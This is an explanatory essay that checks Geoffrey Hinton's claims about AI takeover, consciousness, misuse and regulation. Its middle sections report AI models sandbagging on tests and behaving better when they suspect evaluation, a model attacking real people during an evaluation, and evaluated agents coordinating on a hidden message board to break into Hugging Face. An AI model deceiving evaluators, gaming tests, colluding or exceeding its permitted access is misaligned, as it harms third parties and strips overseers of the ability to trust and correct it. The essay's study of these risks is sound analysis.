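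The argument is weakest for small tasks. An agent that books a flight gains nothing by taking over the airline, and trying would probably get it shut down. The danger grows when goals are open-ended and when agents can act for days unsupervised, and companies are now building such agents.

In September 2026 Hinton gave *The Atlantic* the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). A moderately intelligent agent might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in. Greater intelligence would prevent that misunderstanding, but Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

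Hinton's own proposed remedy also doesn't come up in the episode. Two months earlier, in August 2025, he had said companies should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people more than about power. The only case he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, rejected the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is reasonable, since mothers overrule babies all the time. No one knows how to train such an instinct reliably, either. Hinton has nevertheless become slightly more optimistic about building AI that cares for people, according to a machine-written summary by CEOInterviews.

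### Playing dumb and spotting tests

When Stewart worried that a dangerous AI could pretend to be harmless, Hinton said models "already do that" and "pretend to be dumber than they are" in tests. Researchers had caught models doing this in contrived conditions. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a file warning that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lead to training that removed the skill. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose when given a reason, which is less than Hinton's remark suggests.

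He also described an AI asking its testers to be honest about whether they were testing it. He was probably thinking of the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document that Anthropic published ten days before the episode. One of the model's responses included the line "I think you're testing me" and a request for honesty about what was happening. Similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests.

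Test awareness has since spread. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from showing almost none to nearly the American level within months. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked for test awareness inside the model as well as in its words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

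A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor's behaviour hardly changed. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

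In this case the model behaved better under observation rather than playing dumb. That is worse for Hinton's purposes, because good test results are hard to trust if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

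Models can also wrongly suspect that they are being tested. During one of the Institute's evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

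### The Hugging Face incident

The nearest case yet to the behaviour Hinton fears came the same month, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of that evaluation group and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part. InfoQ's summary of the findings, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), says the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but together pursued goals they could not have achieved alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) called the incident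 "exactly what has been predicted".

The incident supports the subgoal argument. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Access to someone else's computers was a means to that goal. The incident also undermines any assumption that isolating agents will contain them. OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

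But the agents were not trying to gain lasting control over people, and people could still investigate them and change the system afterwards. The agents wrote messages to one another, as human conspirators would but faster, and did not need the form of sharing that Hinton considers decisive. A takeover would require agents to keep control against determined opposition, and the incident is not evidence that these agents could.

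### The 10 to 20 percent figure

Hinton gave Stewart no probability of catastrophe. He spoke of "huge uncertainty" and said that people, himself included, base their predictions on gut feelings. The figure of 10 to 20 percent comes from other interviews and has not always referred to the same thing.

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In 2025 he gave the same range, with no time limit, for the risk of AI taking control, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. That July, Thompson asked whether Hinton put the risk at about 20 percent in the next 20 years. He said "More or less, yes", and agreed that this meant everyone dying. In June 2026 the figure Lichtenberg reported was again 10 to 20 percent within 30 years.

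These are different claims, because an AI could take control without killing anyone and because the time spans differ. A 20% risk over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, roughly three times the annual risk implied by 10% over 30 years (about 0.35%). Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave a lower one out of respect for experts who disagreed. The figure is best read as a rough way of saying that the risk is far from negligible. It is higher than the median answer of 5% in the Grace survey, but more than a third of the researchers surveyed gave at least 10%.

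Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk of extinction in September 2026 as "not grounded on science" and added that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang is right that no scientific method produced the number, and Hinton had said so himself. The bus comparison shows why even a modest risk of extinction would justify great caution, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%, which is what Huang disputes.

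Huang's claim about Hinton's record is easier to check. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Radiologists are still in demand. He told Thompson that he had meant only reading scans and was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. In 2026, according to CEOInterviews, he said instead that he had not fully understood what radiologists do and that demand for healthcare can grow. The second explanation is better because cheaper scans can lead to more scans.

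Hinton was right for decades, against most of his field, that neural networks would work. His biggest error since then was expecting human-level AI far too late. He expected one profession to change faster than it did, but he underestimated what the technology could do. His record gives little reason to trust his dates, but it doesn't suggest that he habitually exaggerates AI's abilities.

### Pink elephants and a prism

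Hinton also believes that some chatbots already have subjective experiences. He told Stewart that most people misunderstand the mind as badly as those who think the Earth is 6,000 years old misunderstand its history. His first argument imagines that he has taken LSD:

1. He says he has the subjective experience of little pink elephants floating in front of him.
2. Most people take this to mean that the elephants are in an inner theatre, his mind, which only he can see.
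3. He could say the same thing in other words: his perceptual system is lying to him, and if it were telling the truth, there would be pink elephants out there.
4. That version mentions only a faulty perceptual system and elephants that don't exist, so experiences are not things in an inner theatre.

The second argument applies this to a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm:

1. The chatbot points correctly at an object in front of it.
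2. Someone secretly puts a prism over the lens, and it points to one side.
3. On learning about the prism, it says the object is straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of seeing it elsewhere.
4. It is using those words exactly as people do, so it has had a subjective experience.

Many philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, join Hinton in rejecting the inner theatre. His claim that his two statements about the elephants mean the same is less convincing. A man with his eyes shut could learn from a brain scan that his visual system was signalling pink elephants, and he could then truthfully make the second statement without seeing anything pink. That statement omits what the experience is like for the person having it, which Thomas Nagel and David Chalmers regard as what a theory of consciousness has to explain. Hinton would answer that it omits nothing, but the translation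 alone doesn't prove that.

Hinton further weakens the prism argument when he says that chatbots deny having experiences only because they learned their beliefs about themselves from people. If so, a chatbot's claim to have had an experience is equally poor evidence. He could rely instead on the chatbot's error and its correction, but then a simple robot that recalibrates its camera might count as having experiences too. Lichtenberg reports a broader objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that language models produce "interactive fiction" about beings and are not beings themselves.

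Kleiner uses Hinton's idea of mortal computation to argue against him. If consciousness is a computation, and some conscious animals can't run programs, then, on Kleiner's definitions, consciousness can't be a program and must be a mortal computation. Today's digital AI would then probably not be conscious. Kleiner assumes that an animal could share a computation with a computer only if it could perform the computer's basic instructions. Someone who thinks the same pattern can arise from quite different parts will reject that assumption, and Kleiner admits the result does not settle the matter.

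Hinton's remaining argument is that researchers describe a model as "aware" of being tested, and that in ordinary speech awareness and consciousness are much the same. But the researchers mean that the model detected a test and could act on that fact. In Ned Block's terms, this is access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning and action. Block distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to have that information.

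The takeover argument requires AI systems to pursue goals competently, set themselves subgoals and resist correction, but not to be conscious. Lichtenberg suggests that the danger would be far less pressing if AI systems were not really beings, but a chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting anything in the way a person does, and the Hugging Face agents did the same damage whether or not they were conscious. Hinton separated the two issues himself when he asked Stewart why he associated turning on humans with being sentient. In a profile by CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says he rarely stresses AI consciousness because it "puts people off from the other safety messages".

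## Misuse, company motives and weak regulation

Hinton told Stewart that misuse was a more urgent danger than AI takeover, and his first example was the US midterm elections, then thirteen months away. He said that someone who wanted to corrupt them would start by collecting detailed data on American citizens. He asked whether Stewart could think of anybody who had been doing that, evidently meaning the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led in early 2025, whose staff had sought access to tax and Social Security records. With enough information about a person, Hinton said, "you know what will trigger them", and AI makes it cheap to write each voter a different message. Stewart compared this to ultra-processed food, and Hinton thought the analogy was good.

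The worry about data had some basis. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE team member at the Social Security Administration had signed a "voter data agreement" with a group that wanted to overturn election results. The agency had found no evidence that the group received any data, and the group wanted to challenge votes rather than persuade voters.

AI was common in the midterm campaign, but mostly in a cruder form than Hinton described. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in November 2026 that campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some used AI only to replace stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas giving an invented monologue. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan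 Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by the 11th of that month, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose this.

These are ads for mass audiences, whereas Hinton feared private messages tailored to one person. Researchers can easily find the ads but can hardly ever find such messages, so the counts can't rule out that somebody tried what he described. But the persuasion experiments suggest that personal data adds less than he assumes, and nobody has shown that either method changed the result.

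### Cambridge Analytica and Brexit

Hinton cited Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union as a precedent. He said that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used detailed Facebook data on voters to target advertising. He added that nobody had properly investigated whether this decided the result, because the people who benefited had won.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did investigate the company, and reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. The ICO (2020) told Parliament that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). Cambridge Analytica did a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, using UKIP's membership records. The Facebook data came from a personality quiz app that also collected information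 about its users' friends, and the part that reached Cambridge Analytica covered about 30 million American voters. The ICO concluded that this data could not have been used in the referendum, but suspected that some of it was used in the 2016 US presidential campaign.

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica relied mostly on standard, freely available software, and that some of its own staff doubted its predictions. The company may have exaggerated when it claimed to have 5,000 data points on every American adult.

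Hinton had the main fact wrong, but part of his complaint is still valid. The regulator investigated possible breaches of data protection law and did not try to measure whether targeted ads changed votes. The Leave campaigns did target voters on Facebook, through the Canadian firm AggregateIQ. Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, called this part of the investigation shallow because the regulator seemed to accept the firm's own account. Lucas had sat on the parliamentary committee that questioned the regulator.

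His complaint fits the question of Russian interference better. Setzer (2020) reported in *British Government Failed to Investigate Russian Interference, U.K. Report Finds* that a parliamentary committee accused the government of "actively avoiding" evidence about it. Meyer (2020) explained in *No one tried to protect the U.K.'s Brexit referendum from Russian interference* that the committee could not settle the question because nobody in the government or the intelligence services had given it an assessment.

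### Weapons, jobs, electricity and the bubble

Stewart also asked about people using AI to invent nerve agents, hoping to hear that this wasn't much of a risk. Hinton said it was a risk but didn't elaborate. Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken the risk of such weapons seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new product two months later. Making such a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as advice, so a model's good answers in a test don't translate directly into successful attacks. But because a disease spreads by itself, even a small increase in the number of people able to start an outbreak would matter a great deal.

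Hinton said AI would probably replace "mundane intellectual labor", though he acknowledged that some economists disagree. Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026) reports that he went further at a Geneva conference in April 2026. He said health care can absorb higher productivity because people always want more of it, but no amount of retraining will save call-centre workers. If superintelligent AI arrives, it will do any new intellectual jobs more cheaply too. Past technologies left people plenty of work because people remained better than machines at many things, so the historical record offers little reassurance if he is right about superintelligence.

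Near the end, Stewart asked where electricity use and a financial bubble belonged among the threats. Hinton said both were real but would not destroy humanity, as an AI takeover might, and weren't as bad as somebody making a virus that was "very lethal, very contagious, and very slow". Both problems have grown since. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Hinton had said that the money in AI was mainly speculation. A year later, Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing, so it has a real business, but it also reported an operating loss and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which is a lot to owe if demand falls short.

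### Why the chatbots came out

Stewart asked whether people were pressing ahead with AI because its possibilities were too good or because the money was too good. "I think for a lot of people, it's the money," Hinton replied, and he named power as another motive. As an example, he said Google had been "very responsible" and kept its chatbots private because it worried about the bad things they would say. OpenAI, he said, released ChatGPT because the first company to release a chatbot stood to gain a lot.

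Google did hold back LaMDA, a capable chatbot it had by 2021. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year after executives refused to release it. CNBC reported that when employees asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed its chance, Jeff Dean, Hinton's former boss there, said the company faced far more "reputational risk" than a start-up.

Besides its reputation, which is partly a commercial concern, Google had another commercial reason to be cautious. Its search advertising brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on ads. After ChatGPT came out, waiting no longer protected those profits, and Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Hinton gave his old employer too much credit, but correcting him strengthens his larger argument, because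 even a cautious company stopped waiting once it had a serious competitor.

OpenAI says it releases systems gradually because this gives society time to adapt and exposes faults that laboratory testing misses. It launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and many of its staff did not expect it to be popular, so quick profit was an unlikely motive. But The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had also feared that rivals would release a chatbot first. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion within two months of the launch, so Hinton was right about the rewards of being first.

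Hinton doesn't think all the companies are equally bad. He told CNN's Jake Tapper, in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has 'progres…*, that OpenAI had moved from safety towards profit, that Meta had always cared more about profit, and that Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety. On a later podcast, quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he said Anthropic was in a bind because it had to raise money to compete. He also said the law required companies to try to maximise profits but did not forbid them from wiping out human beings.

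That overstates the law. American courts give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for a company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Competition is a better explanation than legal duty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg 2025).

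Some of the money goes into politics. Hinton told CBS News in 2025, in remarks quoted by Fortune, that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation even though there was "hardly any". That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund that opposes strict AI laws and started with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The industry is therefore more divided than Hinton's general charge suggests, though the side that wants fewer rules started with more money.

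### Harm to users and the missing trials

Stewart had read about chatbots leading people into suicide and psychosis. He asked why companies had released them without anything like the tests that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. Hinton again said the reason was money.

Six weeks earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Families also sued Character.AI, which Shazeer and De Freitas founded after leaving Google, and Google itself, which had since rehired both men. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle several of the cases.

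Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

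These are allegations, and suicide usually has several causes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The figure shows how many vulnerable people depend on ChatGPT's answers, but not whether ChatGPT harmed them, since many may have been suicidal already and some may have found it helpful.

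Drug-style testing might have helped, although chatbots are harder to test than drugs. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, while a company may change its chatbot every few weeks and people use it for anything. A trial of a few thousand people could also easily miss a rare harm. But testers can look for some faults before release, such as the one OpenAI admitted in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Hinton's own proposal to Tapper was modest. He said the very least governments could do was insist that big companies test their chatbots significantly.

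### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Hinton told Stewart that the world needed strong democratic governments that cooperated on regulation, but was moving fast towards authoritarian governments and less regulation. He said leadership would have to come from Europe and China, because it would not come from the US "for another 3 and 1/2 years", roughly the rest of Donald Trump's term.

His description of federal policy was accurate. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The states have done more. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

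Hinton was less fair to American politicians, though he told Stewart that Senator Bernie Sanders was "getting the idea". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders organised a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Ma reported that Hinton thought the comparison with the FDA had resonated with lawmakers. Hinton also called for independent evaluators to test models for the government, and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act.

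The same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill giving the government power to shut down dangerous AI systems, but another Republican blocked it with a single objection, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The episode suggests that Congress lacks agreement more than understanding. Hinton said such a kill switch would not work in the long run.

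Hinton said Europe's regulations were "very weak" but "better than nothing". The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and its code of practice includes loss of human control as one of these risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The companies still do much of the testing themselves, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. "Very weak" still seems harsh, because the EU's system is the only one of the three with binding rules aimed at takeover and large fines to enforce them.

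Hinton's optimism about China came partly from meeting a member of the Politburo, the 24 men who he said control the country. The man was an engineer who had done postdoctoral work at Imperial College London, a description that fits Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Hinton said the man "really understood" the danger of AI takeover, and that many Chinese leaders are engineers who understand the technology better than "a bunch of lawyers" do.

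One conversation is weak evidence about 24 people, especially when the official had a strong incentive to impress a Nobel laureate. As Stewart suspected, Chinese law gives the state more control over releases than the American government has. Companies must put public chatbots through a security assessment, register them, and label AI-generated content. But those rules are mostly about political content and social order. A safety framework that Chinese authorities issued in September 2025 discusses AI escaping human control, but it is voluntary.

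### Will rivals cooperate?

Hinton predicted that countries would keep competing to make AI smarter but would share ways to stop it taking over. If China worked out how to build a superintelligence that didn't want control, he said, China would gladly tell everyone, because it doesn't want AI taking over in the US either. He didn't expect countries to cooperate against election manipulation, since governments are "all doing it to each other".

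Governments share an interest in preventing an AI takeover, but knowledge that makes AI safer is hard to separate from knowledge that makes it more capable. Human feedback training grew largely out of safety research, and it also turned language models into products that people would pay for. An AI that reliably does what its makers intend is less likely to take over and more useful to an army, so a government might well keep the method for building one secret. Stewart raised another difficulty, that nobody could be sure a supposedly harmless AI wasn't pretending. Incident reports, test designs and containment standards are easier to share because they reveal less about how to build a better model.

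Cooperation so far has mostly been at that easier end. The US and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and a year later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations then set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (Okic, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, 2026). The US voted against appointing its members. The panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026 (UN News, 2026), warned of catastrophic harm, whether from people misusing AI or from AI acting by itself (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). Days later governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI, where Secretary-General António Guterres said an experiment was under way on societies "without a plan,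 and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026).

In October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter, described by Constantin, calling for an international body to record containment failures and set containment standards for models that can hack. That is a sensible place to start, because nobody would have to reveal how they train their models.

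The other half of the prediction, that rivals won't help one another make AI smarter, was more likely to come true. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and AsiaOne reported that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The more hopeful half, that rivals will share ways to prevent an AI takeover, hasn't been tested yet because nobody has a proven method to share.

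### Science funding and the American lead

Hinton told Stewart that the US was ahead of China in AI, but by less than it thought, and that it was "going to lose that". Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in December 2026. Some of their progress comes from training on American models' outputs, though Reuters found disagreement in November over how much. If much of it does, China will find it harder to overtake the US than to catch up.

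Hinton expected the US to fall behind because of how it was treating basic science. He said cutting grants and attacking research universities was the one thing to do if you wanted to "kneecap a country" over 20 years. The Trump administration had cancelled thousands of grants and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts in early 2026, so the damage has been smaller than Hinton feared. But a researcher who loses a grant may leave science for good, and Hinton's 20-year forecast can't be checked until the 2040s.

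To show what such funding can do, he said that all the basic research behind deep learning had probably cost less than one B-1 bomber. The US Air Force puts the price of a B-1 at about $317 million. Spread over the 26 years from the backpropagation paper to the 2012 network, that is around $12 million a year, or 100 grants of $120,000. His claim is believable for a small, unfashionable field. But there are no proper accounts, and the total would be much higher if it included the graphics chips, labelled photographs and industrial laboratories that also made the breakthrough possible.

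### Brake or steering wheel

Opponents of stricter regulation argue that it would do more harm than good. "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen put it more strongly in a 2023 manifesto: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If AI finds cures, every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Opponents add that start-ups can't afford the lawyers that big companies can, and that China won't slow down.

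Hinton accepts much of this. He told Stewart that the possible benefits in health care and education were so great that development would not stop. But in Geneva in April 2026, he rejected opponents' description of AI as an accelerator and regulation as a brake, saying that regulation is really the steering wheel. According to Okic's account, he told delegates that a car with no brake is in trouble going downhill, but "you're in even more trouble if there's no steering wheel".

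The headline writer had a point, because some of what Hinton supports would slow development. The FDA keeps a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, which often takes years. Independent evaluators could steer AI development by publishing what they find, but they would also act as a brake if they could block a release. On 22 October 2025, two weeks after the Stewart episode, Hinton signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The steering wheel comparison fits his policy for ordinary AI well enough, but he wants a brake on superintelligence, and the case for that depends on how seriously one takes the risk of takeover.
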